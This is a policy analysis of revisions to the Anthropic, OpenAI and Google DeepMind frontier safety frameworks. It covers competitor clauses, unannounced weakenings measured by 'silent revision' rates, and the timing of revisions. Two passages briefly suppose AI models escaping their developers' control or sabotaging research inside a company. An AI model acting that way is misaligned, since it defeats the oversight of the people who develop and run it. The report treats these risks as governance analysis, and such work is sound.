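In Appendix A of the RSP, Anthropic describes three scenarios in which its rivals' position or behaviour would oblige it to do more. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in the current version are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model would not count as highly capable just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

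The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The company then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It promises to delay development and deployment until it has that argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

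This is the closest remaining commitment to Anthropic's old promise to pause, and it covers training as well as release. But the required delay can last no longer than Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic was four months ahead and needed a year to make its argument. If its rivals kept working at the same pace, it would have to delay for four months at most and could then resume without having made the argument.

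The standard of evidence also makes the duty harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic needs clear evidence about every competitor before the duty begins, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Companies often keep unreleased models secret, so clear evidence must be rare.

The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to develop one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its own work until it does. This requirement doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

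Neither scenario covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic feared this situation when it rewrote the policy, and it is probably the one in which delaying would be hardest. Anthropic may still choose to pause, but Appendix A doesn't require it to. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so whether it must delay now depends mainly on what it knows about its rivals.

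The third scenario, "General upleveling", covers more than highly capable models. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard, but does not necessarily have to delay anything. GovAI considers this a valuable addition because it supports a "race to the top" and encourages other companies to copy it. However, the cost condition could exclude some important measures. Google, for example, might be able to spread the cost of a security system across its whole business in a way that Anthropic could not.

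Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It hopes the commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also invest in showing that they take safety seriously.

### When one company's restraint helps

Marginal risk is most relevant to misuse, because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Four of them block 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and the fifth blocks 50. A determined attacker will use the fifth model, so a sixth company with strong safeguards adds little risk, and strengthening those safeguards further would make little difference. The same reasoning applies to theft, since a thief can steal the least protected weights. Google DeepMind therefore describes its recommended security levels as "of limited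 social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

Restraint also has a drawback if a company that pauses alone falls behind. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that this collective action problem is real, but says Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation that binds everyone. In March 2026, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei has since called for legislation, which partly addresses the criticism.

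Rivals' good behaviour could even reduce the security that a company needs. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect its most advanced models against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties bound by such a regime would not have to guard their model weights against one another.

The argument is much weaker for harm that a company's own models might cause without an attacker. If models might escape their developers' control, a rival's careless model adds a second possible source of catastrophe. Suppose two companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. If one company eliminates its risk, the total falls to 2 percent, even if the other changes nothing.

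Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company lists rivals' safeguards as a factor when it assesses misuse, but not when it assesses deployment of models that accelerate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's rule on marginal risk can apply to any kind of threat.

Even against misuse, safeguards are still useful when another developer's model is poorly protected, because some attackers will not find that model and its developer may later repair or withdraw it. But if other companies have lowered their safeguards in the meantime, attackers can switch to one of their models.

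### How the standard could fall without anyone choosing it

If each company sets its safeguards by looking at the others, a mistake or lapse at one can lower the standard for all, even if the comparison seems reasonable for any one company.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each have safeguards that block 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse. Under a simplified version of OpenAI's third condition, a company may weaken its safeguards if they would still block at least one more attempt per 100 than those of its least careful rival. If each company has accurate information about its rivals' safeguards, none can weaken its own, because both of its rivals block 90.

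But suppose each company underestimates its rivals by five points, perhaps because it hears about successful attacks on their models but not about the attacks they stop. The companies then take turns to adjust:

| Move | Company | Least careful rival's actual level | What the company believes | Company's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| 2 | B | 86 | 81 | 82 |
| 3 | C | 82 | 77 | 78 |
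| 4 | A | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| 5 | B | 74 | 69 | 70 |
| 6 | C | 70 | 65 | 66 |

After six moves, an attacker who picks the weakest model succeeds 34 times in 100, up from 10. Each company believes it is still more careful than its least careful rival, and each move lets through only four more attacks per 100 than the weakest model did before. None of them would choose to go from blocking 90 attacks per 100 to blocking 66 in one step.

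The example depends on the companies all underestimating one another's safeguards. If they overestimated them instead, the clauses would not allow them to weaken their own. The clauses also permit a reduction without requiring it, and a company might keep its safeguards as they are to protect its reputation. But a real lapse at one company could have a similar effect even if nobody made an error. If C's level fell to 70, A and B could each drop to 71.

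OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this process. OpenAI must confirm the facts about a rival, which should catch some errors, and must share information about its own safeguards, which lets rivals judge them more accurately. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it would have to strengthen them again if the rival improved its own. The condition on overall risk would help most if OpenAI measured the increase in risk from a fixed starting point. The framework doesn't specify one, so OpenAI could measure the effect of each reduction against a level of risk that earlier reductions had already raised.

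OpenAI and Google DeepMind use more stable baselines when they measure what a model can do. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures a model's contribution to misuse relative to a world without generative AI. Neither has set a similar baseline for comparing its safeguards with those of rivals.

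Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 protections sets a minimum level of safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It has no comparable minimum for other threats. Its upleveling commitment can also lead it to strengthen safeguards when a competitor improves its own. Google DeepMind's comparisons with competitors are the hardest for outsiders to monitor, since the company can make them without announcing them.

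### Whether any company has invoked its clause

It is unclear whether any company had relied on one of these clauses by December 2026. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment under section 4.3, but it would not have to announce a decision to count rivals' models as part of the baseline risk. Google DeepMind could have used its comparisons in any safety case without the public knowing.

In July 2026 Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen, but it was referring to the effects of pausing alone, not to its own use of marginal risk. The policy allows Anthropic to pause outside the three scenarios, so its training delay in November doesn't show that it invoked the "Anthropic in the lead" commitment.

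## What each company told readers about its changes

Few people will compare two versions of a framework line by line. Most readers probably learn about a revision from what the company publishes with it, such as a blog post or a list of changes. If the company leaves out a change, these readers may keep relying on a promise the company has dropped, even though both versions are public.

### Redlines, lists and blog posts

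Anthropic documents its smaller revisions most fully. It published redlines for five of its eight revisions (RSP 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4). These are marked-up copies that show every difference between two versions. Zhu writes "five of seven", but the study's appendix lists all eight revisions. On its website, Anthropic also lists the old versions, describes each update and promises to log future changes there and in the policy.

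Anthropic explained some changes more fully than others. For version 2.2, it said which insiders the ASL-3 security standard excluded before and after the change, so readers could see that the standard had become easier to meet. For version 3.3, it wrote only that it "revises" its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and readers need the redline to find out what changed.

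Anthropic published no redline for RSP 3.0, its largest revision. It explained its reasons at length instead, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that a company can revise its framework openly. But Anthropic's account did not fully list the changes. The revision made 86 material changes, and Zhu counted three separate items in the account, which ran to more than 14,000 words.

OpenAI ended its 2025 framework with a list of twelve numbered items. It called them "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete. In the list, it states openly that it is removing persuasion, moving nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories and giving safety drills a lower priority. Four items begin with "clarify", including the one on marginal risk. There, OpenAI promises to outline its "approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous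 system, but it does not mention that the new section 4.3 lets it lower its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind announced versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework in blog posts. The text of version 3.0 gives the numbers and dates of earlier versions but does not list what changed. In April 2026 the company included a six-item list of changes in version 3.1, but instead of publishing a separate announcement, it added two sentences to its September 2025 post. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that every earlier version had a separate announcement.

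All six items describe something new or more detailed, such as the TCLs, the higher security level and a glossary. None describes any of the several rules that Google DeepMind relaxed in the revision. Readers can still compare the versions themselves, because Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists all four and version 3.1 links to the older texts.

### Measuring what the accounts leave out

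Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's own account does not identify. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn both things. This includes cases in which the company names a group of commitments and says which way it changed them.
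- **Partly announced:** the company names the commitment or the group, but not the direction or content of the change.
- **Silent:** the company published an account but does not mention even the group.

The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

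Google DeepMind made 32 changes between FSF 2.0 and 3.0. In its blog post, it announced 8, partly announced 11 and left out 13. The omission rate is therefore 0.75 (24 ÷ 32) under the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as omissions, and 0.41 (13 ÷ 32) under the lenient measure, which does not. A reader of the post would have learned the direction of one change in four.

| Revision | Form of account | Words | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
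|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 4,710 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | Announcement | 14,274 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| PF Beta to 2 | List | 1,971 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| FSF 2.0 to 3.0 | Announcement | 863 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| FSF 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 358 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Together, the three companies announced 103 of 266 changes, partly announced 98 and left out 65. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is 61 percent, and the share left out entirely (the lenient rate) is 24 percent. When each company's revisions are combined, the strict rates are similar, at 62 percent for Anthropic, 57 percent for OpenAI and 63 percent for Google DeepMind.

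Anthropic's figure leaves out its redlined revisions, which score zero by definition because a redline marks every difference. Zhu tested this on RSP 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but readers of Anthropic's written notes alone would have missed one and learned only the subject of another. The notes omitted a change to which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether to cover that model in a Risk Report. On its website, Anthropic had described everything beyond its two main updates as "smaller edits for style and clarity".

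The number of separate items in an account seems to matter more than its length. Zhu compared eight revisions by six companies and found that the strict rate fell as the number of items rose, with a rank correlation of −0.58. The correlation with length in words was −0.24. Eight revisions are too few to settle the question. The two forms of account, announcements and lists, had strict rates of 70 percent and 61 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

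The strict rate is also the more stable of the two measures. When Claude repeated the coding, it labeled changes "partly announced" far more often than Zhu had, so Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. After this review, the strict rate across all six companies fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. Most of the drop in the lenient rate came from changes that Zhu had first labeled silent but then decided the company had hinted at.

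The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text, because a company may partly announce ten changes in one sentence, such as "we have changed our security requirements". When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate across the six companies fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

### Changes that the companies did not mention

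The table gives examples of changes that the companies left out of their accounts.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it cannot keep up with its safety procedures | If safeguards are not ready, Anthropic "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| PF Beta to 2 | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
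| FSF 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three councils, including the "Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| FSF 3.0 to 3.1 | The framework "will be updated at least once a year" | The framework "will be reviewed at least once a year" |

Anthropic's omission is the most important of the four, since the pause was the best-known promise in any of the frameworks. RSP 2.0 let Anthropic try temporary measures before pausing, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. Sixteen months later, in 2026, Anthropic openly dropped the remaining duty to pause and drew far more criticism, although RSP 2.0 had already removed part of the commitment that critics regretted losing.

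Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP called for security tests by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned", along with an audit based on samples of the company's controls. With RSP 3.0, Anthropic moved this subject to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, where it says its controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". The framework keeps the idea of outside checks but omits much of the detail, and Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 does not connect the two documents.

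The promise OpenAI dropped matters because outside researchers and governments can find dangers that a company's own staff miss. The 2023 wording did not specify who would get access or to which models, but it did not depend on OpenAI's judgment that a particular release needed a closer look. The new clause depends on that judgment and does not mention governments. None of the twelve items in the change log covers this change or the footnote on fine-tuned and compressed models.

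Someone who read only Google DeepMind's two accounts of its changes could wrongly conclude that the company had become more open about who makes its decisions. In September 2025, it did not mention that it had removed the names of the councils. In April 2026, it listed a new "description of our internal governance structure" among its changes, but that description does not name any councils either.

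A partly announced change can be misleading too. In the 2025 post, Flynn and colleagues write that the company "sharpened" its CCL definitions, but in the same revision it removed the "2x" figure from the threshold for accelerating AI research. Zhu codes this change as partly announced because the post names the thresholds, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that one had become less precise.

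Zhu is sometimes generous in classifying a change as "announced". In RSP 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to delete model weights, and its announcement does not mention deletion. Zhu still counts the change as announced because Anthropic gave the general direction when it said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader would know that Anthropic had loosened such commitments, but not that it had dropped the most drastic one.

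Across the six companies, the strict rate of unmentioned changes was 78 percent for governance, which includes who makes decisions, and 53 percent for the action that a test result requires. Zhu did not test this difference statistically, but it suggests that companies are more forthcoming about required actions than about governance.

### Weakened promises and the question of intent

Zhu also asked whether companies are more open about strengthening their frameworks than about weakening them. Across the six companies, readers could not fully identify 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). If every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But changes in the same revision are not independent, because the same people usually describe them in the same document, so the evidence is weaker than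 that figure implies.

Zhu does not break the gap down by company, but the published rates for each revision allow it:

| Company | Weakenings not fully announced | Strengthenings not fully announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 64 of 103 (62%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| OpenAI | 19 of 30 (63%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Google DeepMind | 23 of 23 (100%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

Google DeepMind accounts for the entire gap between how fully these three companies announced their strengthenings and their weakenings. In its accounts of its two latest revisions, it fully identified none of the 23 weakenings but identified most of the strengthenings. Anthropic and OpenAI together did not fully announce 62 percent of their weakenings and 62 percent of their strengthenings, though they strengthened so few commitments that a modest gap might not show up in these figures. In its first revision, Anthropic was more open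 about weakenings than about strengthenings.

The gap also nearly disappears on the lenient reading. The six companies said nothing about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. Companies mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are less likely to tell readers that they weakened a promise than that they strengthened one.

This doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In her account, work is so specialized that nobody sees all the small departures from the rules together. If the same is true here, the people who write a change log record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. That would explain why many changes are missing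 from the logs, but not why changes that weaken a framework are missing more often.

The second explanation is that organizations describe the parts of their formal rules that reflect well on them and pay less attention to the rest. Zhu thinks this fits the gap better, but adds that people who write a change log may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they helped create. Google DeepMind's record is consistent with that. A short post about new features would leave out nearly every weakening even if nobody had decided to conceal one, and the effect on readers would be the same as if somebody had.

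### Replaced files and missing versions

A company can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. To look for such changes, Zhu saved each file with a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. This turned up nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label or at the same web address. Five came from the three companies compared here:

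- Anthropic added a link to RSP 2.0 and removed a line from the table of contents of RSP 2.1.
- OpenAI corrected punctuation and removed a duplicated passage in PF version 2.
- Google DeepMind replaced FSF 2.0 twice, first to correct the spelling of a contributor's name and then to add a page recording a corrected link.

None of these replacements changed a commitment. The only material changes Zhu found were in a file from Meta, which narrowed the range of models its framework covered without changing the version number. So there is no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has weakened its rules this way, although the search could miss a file that a company replaced before anyone saved a copy.

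A more serious problem is that Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework. The change log describes four versions, published between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu could find only the newest on the host website. According to the log, version 1.1 revised the risk tiers in all four of the document's categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered those tiers.

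That version came out six days after RSP 3.0. Anthropic keeps a better public record of the RSP, which is voluntary, than of the compliance framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Its wording on security audits now appears only in the compliance framework, so readers can no longer follow that commitment through the RSP archive.

### A list of every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The law already requires some developers to justify changes, but a company can explain thoroughly why it revised its framework and still leave out most of what it changed, as Anthropic did with RSP 3.0.

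The work would be modest for a company that has already debated these changes internally. RSP 3.0 would have needed 86 entries. At 30 words each, they would total about 2,600 words, less than a fifth the length of the account Anthropic published. OpenAI would have needed 42 entries instead of twelve, and Google DeepMind 32 for version 3.0 and 27 for version 3.1.

Zhu considers a redline sufficient to meet the duty. That is reasonable for small revisions, where a redline would show a one-word change such as "updated" to "reviewed". It would help much less with a complete rewrite such as RSP 3.0. The redline would have shown pages of deleted text next to pages of new text, and readers would still have had to work out which new rule, if any, replaced each old one.

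A list of changes would not settle every dispute. The company would decide which changes are material and could describe a weaker rule as a clarification. Some changes also tighten one part of a commitment and loosen another, so their direction is open to argument. But a wrong entry gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge, while if a change isn't listed, they have to find it themselves. This matters most to auditors, who check a company's conduct against its current rules. If they don't know that a rule used to be stricter, they may confirm that the company complied without noticing that compliance had become easier.

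## Why the revisions came in clusters

The three companies had revised their frameworks twelve times by December 2026. Ten of those revisions came in two short periods, four between February and May 2025 and six between February and July 2026. The table lists the revisions beside outside events that might explain the timing.

| Date | Framework revision | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | | Donald Trump takes office and repeals his predecessor's order on AI safety; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
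| 4 February 2025 | FSF 2.0 | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | | AI summit in Paris |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | |
| 15 April 2025 | PF 2 | OpenAI releases o3 the next day |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 on 22 May |
| 2 August 2025 | | EU duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 22 September 2025 | FSF 3.0 | California's governor signs the state's frontier AI law a week later |
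| 1 January 2026 | | California's law takes effect |
| Mid-February 2026 | | AI summit in New Delhi |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | |
| 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.1 | |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | |

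### Are the clusters real?

All three companies revised their frameworks within ten weeks in early 2025, but the timing is only weak evidence that they were responding to something they shared. They made five revisions that year, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind and one by OpenAI. If they had picked the dates at random, the chance of all three revising within some ten-week period would have been about 28 percent.

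Anthropic made five of the six revisions in the 2026 cluster, and OpenAI made none. Without Anthropic's smaller updates, six revisions remain across the three companies (RSP 2.0, FSF 2.0, PF 2, FSF 3.0, RSP 3.0 and FSF 3.1). The gaps between them are 16, 10, 23, 22 and 7 weeks, so they are spread fairly evenly over a year and a half.

There may therefore be less to explain than the dates suggest. Even so, critics and defenders disagree about why each company revised when it did. Each of the five main explanations leads to predictions about both the timing and the content of the revisions.

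| Explanation | Timing it predicts | Content it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A more hostile political climate | After January 2025 | Looser promises at all three companies, especially where they relied on government help |
| Competition | After a rival pulls ahead or loosens its rules | More freedom to do what rivals do |
| Summits and legal deadlines | Shortly before a known date | Additions that organizers or lawmakers had asked for |
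| Models nearing thresholds | Shortly before a model reaches a threshold | Changes to the rule that is about to apply |
| Ordinary review | At regular intervals | Repairs and additions, some stricter and some looser |

A company's stated reasons for revising its framework are better evidence than the timing of the revision, since a summit, a new law or a model release is nearly always close by. But companies choose which reasons to make public.

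### The political climate

Only Anthropic has named politics as a reason. When it announced RSP 3.0, it listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three problems with its old policy. The other two were ambiguous tests and safeguards it could hardly build alone. Anthropic wrote that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions about safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

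Anthropic had counted on governments to help with its highest safeguards. When that help looked unlikely to come, keeping its old promises would have been a heavier burden than it had planned for. The company did not claim that anyone had pressed it to loosen its rules.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not given an equivalent reason when announcing their revisions. In April 2025 OpenAI cited increasingly capable models and the need for real-world safeguards. Flynn and colleagues attribute Google DeepMind's changes to research, work with outside experts, evolving best practices and lessons from earlier versions. The fact that neither company mentioned politics is weak evidence that it played no part, since a company that wants the government's goodwill has little reason to blame it in public.

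The timing does not fit well with the idea that the new administration prompted these revisions. FSF 2.0 came fifteen days after the inauguration, which left very little time to plan and write a new framework, and on balance it was stricter than the version it replaced. RSP 3.0 came much later, but according to Drake Thomas, staff were already discussing such a policy by January 2025. The new administration's policies can hardly have given Anthropic the idea, though they may have helped persuade its leaders to adopt it.

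In the revisions that Zhu traced, weakenings made up about the same share of the changes before and after the change of government in January 2025. Excluding additions, they were 82 percent of the changes in RSP 2.0, which Anthropic published before the 2024 election, and 83 percent of the changes in the four later revisions combined. If the new government had turned the companies towards looser rules, that share should have risen. One earlier revision is a weak basis for comparison, but it shows that a company could loosen its rules heavily under the previous administration.

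OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 seems to fit the change of US administration better, because the new administration was hostile to efforts against disinformation. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, under the same administration. Outside the United States, Goldman and Kahn report that a draft of the EU's code of practice had also downgraded tests for disinformation from mandatory to voluntary, which concerned some members of the European Parliament.

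Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the most striking coincidence of dates, but it probably didn't cause the rewrite. In the week Anthropic published RSP 3.0, the Defense Department was pressing the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump issued his order three days after the policy came out. If government pressure had caused the rewrite, we would expect Anthropic to have conceded something the government wanted, but the disputed limits weren't in the RSP and Anthropic kept them. The long drafting period is further evidence against the dispute as a cause.

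### Competition

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan cited rivals "blazing ahead" when he explained why the company ended its pause commitment. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation. This is the closest Google DeepMind comes to describing competition as a factor, but the remark concerns the pace of AI development, not the company's reasons for revising its framework.

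For OpenAI, the clearest evidence of competitive pressure is the competitor clause in its 2025 text. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says the rewrite came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The framework's new automated tests would suit a company under pressure to release models faster, but they would equally suit one that could now improve its models more often, which is the reason OpenAI gave.

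Competition explains the content of these revisions better than their dates. The companies were competing throughout the period, so competition could explain almost any date. The closest thing to a sudden shock was the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which showed that a Chinese developer was closer to the American companies than many had assumed. Google DeepMind published FSF 2.0 two weeks later, with a new sentence making its adoption of the protocols depend on other companies. It could have added that sentence in two weeks, but it probably couldn't have written the rest of the revision in that time.

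Anthropic gave its rivals an excuse to loosen their own rules when it dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, but the evidence up to December 2026 suggests that they did not follow. Google DeepMind published a stricter framework seven weeks after Anthropic's change, though that may have been too soon to show any reaction. OpenAI had more than nine months to respond, but it left its framework unchanged and added safeguards in practice.

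### Summits and legal deadlines

Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024 and its second six days before the Paris summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted the approaching Paris meeting, but the executives it interviewed gave technical reasons for the update. Companies at Seoul had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. Google DeepMind's first version already met that promise, so it did not need a second, although a summit is a good occasion to release one.

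The other companies did not follow this pattern. Anthropic published RSP 2.1 seven weeks after the Paris summit, and OpenAI published its new framework nine weeks after it. None of the three revised its framework in the weeks before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, and RSP 3.0 came out a few days after that summit ended.

Legal deadlines match the timing of revisions to the main frameworks no better. FSF 3.0 came seven weeks after the EU duties began, and none of the three companies revised its framework in the three months before California's law took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote separate documents for the new laws. Anthropic's first Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025, just before the Californian deadline. OpenAI linked its Frontier Governance Framework to these laws when announcing it, which is direct testimony that they prompted the document. Because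 these separate documents could hold their legal commitments, both companies had less reason to time changes to the RSP or the PF around the law.

Google DeepMind's case is less clear. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes three of the six listed changes in FSF 3.1 as editorial: more detail on risk management, a description of internal governance and a glossary. A company might well add these with regulators in mind. A footnote in the framework also lists Anthropic's compliance document for the Californian law among comparable texts, so Google DeepMind evidently knew of the law when it wrote FSF 3.1. But it has not given the law as a reason in its announcements, and the additions would help any reader.

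### Models close to their thresholds

Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 is the one that most closely matches a model release. It narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. For AI research, it was more concerned about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft. The argument may be right, but the approaching release explains the timing that week, because Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard.

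RSP 2.1, published seven weeks before the same release, contains a similar change that attracted little notice. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. An ASL-3 model was on the way, so it would soon have had to define the tests for ASL-4. It dropped the promise, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

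For RSP 3.0, the evidence includes Anthropic's own explanation as well as the timing. The company wrote that it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". By then it was also struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research.

The evidence on OpenAI's 2025 revision is weaker. The company released o3 the day after it published the new framework, but its announcement doesn't link the two, and it isn't clear which of the old rules o3 would have broken. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week, without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. OpenAI was releasing models so often that a framework published on almost any date would have come out close to a release.

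OpenAI has been much more explicit about the rewrite it began in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* points out that OpenAI first published its framework "well before models approached" critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" because of the progress of its upcoming models. It also cites the recent evidence about Astra's abilities and the recent break-in at Hugging Face.

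OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it granted that the incident had underlined their urgency, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But at least some of the measures seem to have been a direct reaction. According to OpenAI's own account, immediately after the break-in it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet, and then built stronger isolation for that work.

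These steps were burdensome, and they made OpenAI's practice stricter. A model close to a threshold can therefore lead a company to either loosen or tighten its requirements. Anthropic lowered a requirement shortly before having to meet it, while OpenAI added requirements when it found that its old ones did not cover the danger.

At Google DeepMind, one reason appears to be a change in how models gain abilities. Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor in February 2025 that new models could become more capable by using extra computing power while they work on an answer, and that agents would soon take on more tasks. Safety tests and safeguards therefore had to change too. This may explain why FSF 2.0 weakened the commitment on testing by replacing the earlier schedule with a promise of "regular" tests. The first framework had tied that schedule mainly to growth in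 computing power, which is a poor guide if a model can improve without a much larger training run. Google DeepMind did not give this reason itself, and it could have adopted a better schedule instead.

### Ordinary review and repair

Google DeepMind seems to revise its framework on a regular schedule. Its versions came 263, 230 and 207 days apart, or roughly every seven to nine months, and the company attributes its changes to experience and research. No newer version had appeared by 5 December 2026, but FSF 3.1 was then 232 days old, which is within that range. The mixture of stricter and looser changes also fits a periodic review better than an attempt to escape a particular rule. A regular schedule can explain the timing of the revisions, but not why the company stopped naming its safety councils.

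Anthropic revised its framework at irregular intervals, ranging from 27 to 392 days, and four of the shortest gaps followed the RSP 3.0 rewrite. Most of those updates corrected or extended it. For example, Anthropic changed two passages in version 3.1 because readers found them unclear, and had to revise one of them again in version 3.4.

Version 3.4 also dealt with more ordinary problems. Anthropic had required itself to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It reduced this to at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing. It also allowed a report to describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add last-minute developments. Most of the 2026 cluster consists of edits like these, which can be explained without reference to an election, a summit or a rival.

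OpenAI revised its framework only once in three years, and the second version had been in force for almost twenty months by December 2026. If OpenAI reviewed the text regularly in that time, the reviews did not lead to a new version.

### What twelve revisions can show about cause

The twelve revisions are few, and they aren't independent. Anthropic made eight of them, several to correct the previous one. OpenAI made only one, which can't show a pattern. Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, and found that weakenings fell from 78 to 72 percent of changes, excluding additions, across all the companies studied. Zhu warns that there are too few cases to support a causal claim. For the three companies here, the only revisions after that date are RSP 3.0 and FSF 3.1, which are too different for an average to describe either.

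The possible causes also came close together. In January 2025, a new US administration took office, DeepSeek released R1, and some Anthropic staff were already discussing the policy that became RSP 3.0. Politics, competition and technical progress could each help explain a revision published in the following months. Publication dates make the cause harder to identify because a company may have decided on the revision many months earlier. An event in the week before publication is unlikely to have caused a long rewrite, though it could explain a late edit or the choice of day.

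All three companies faced the same US administration and much the same competition, yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic loosened its rules while Google DeepMind tightened its own. Shared pressures may have contributed to these decisions, but they can't explain why the companies moved in opposite directions without something particular to each company, such as how much it had promised and how soon it would have to keep those promises.

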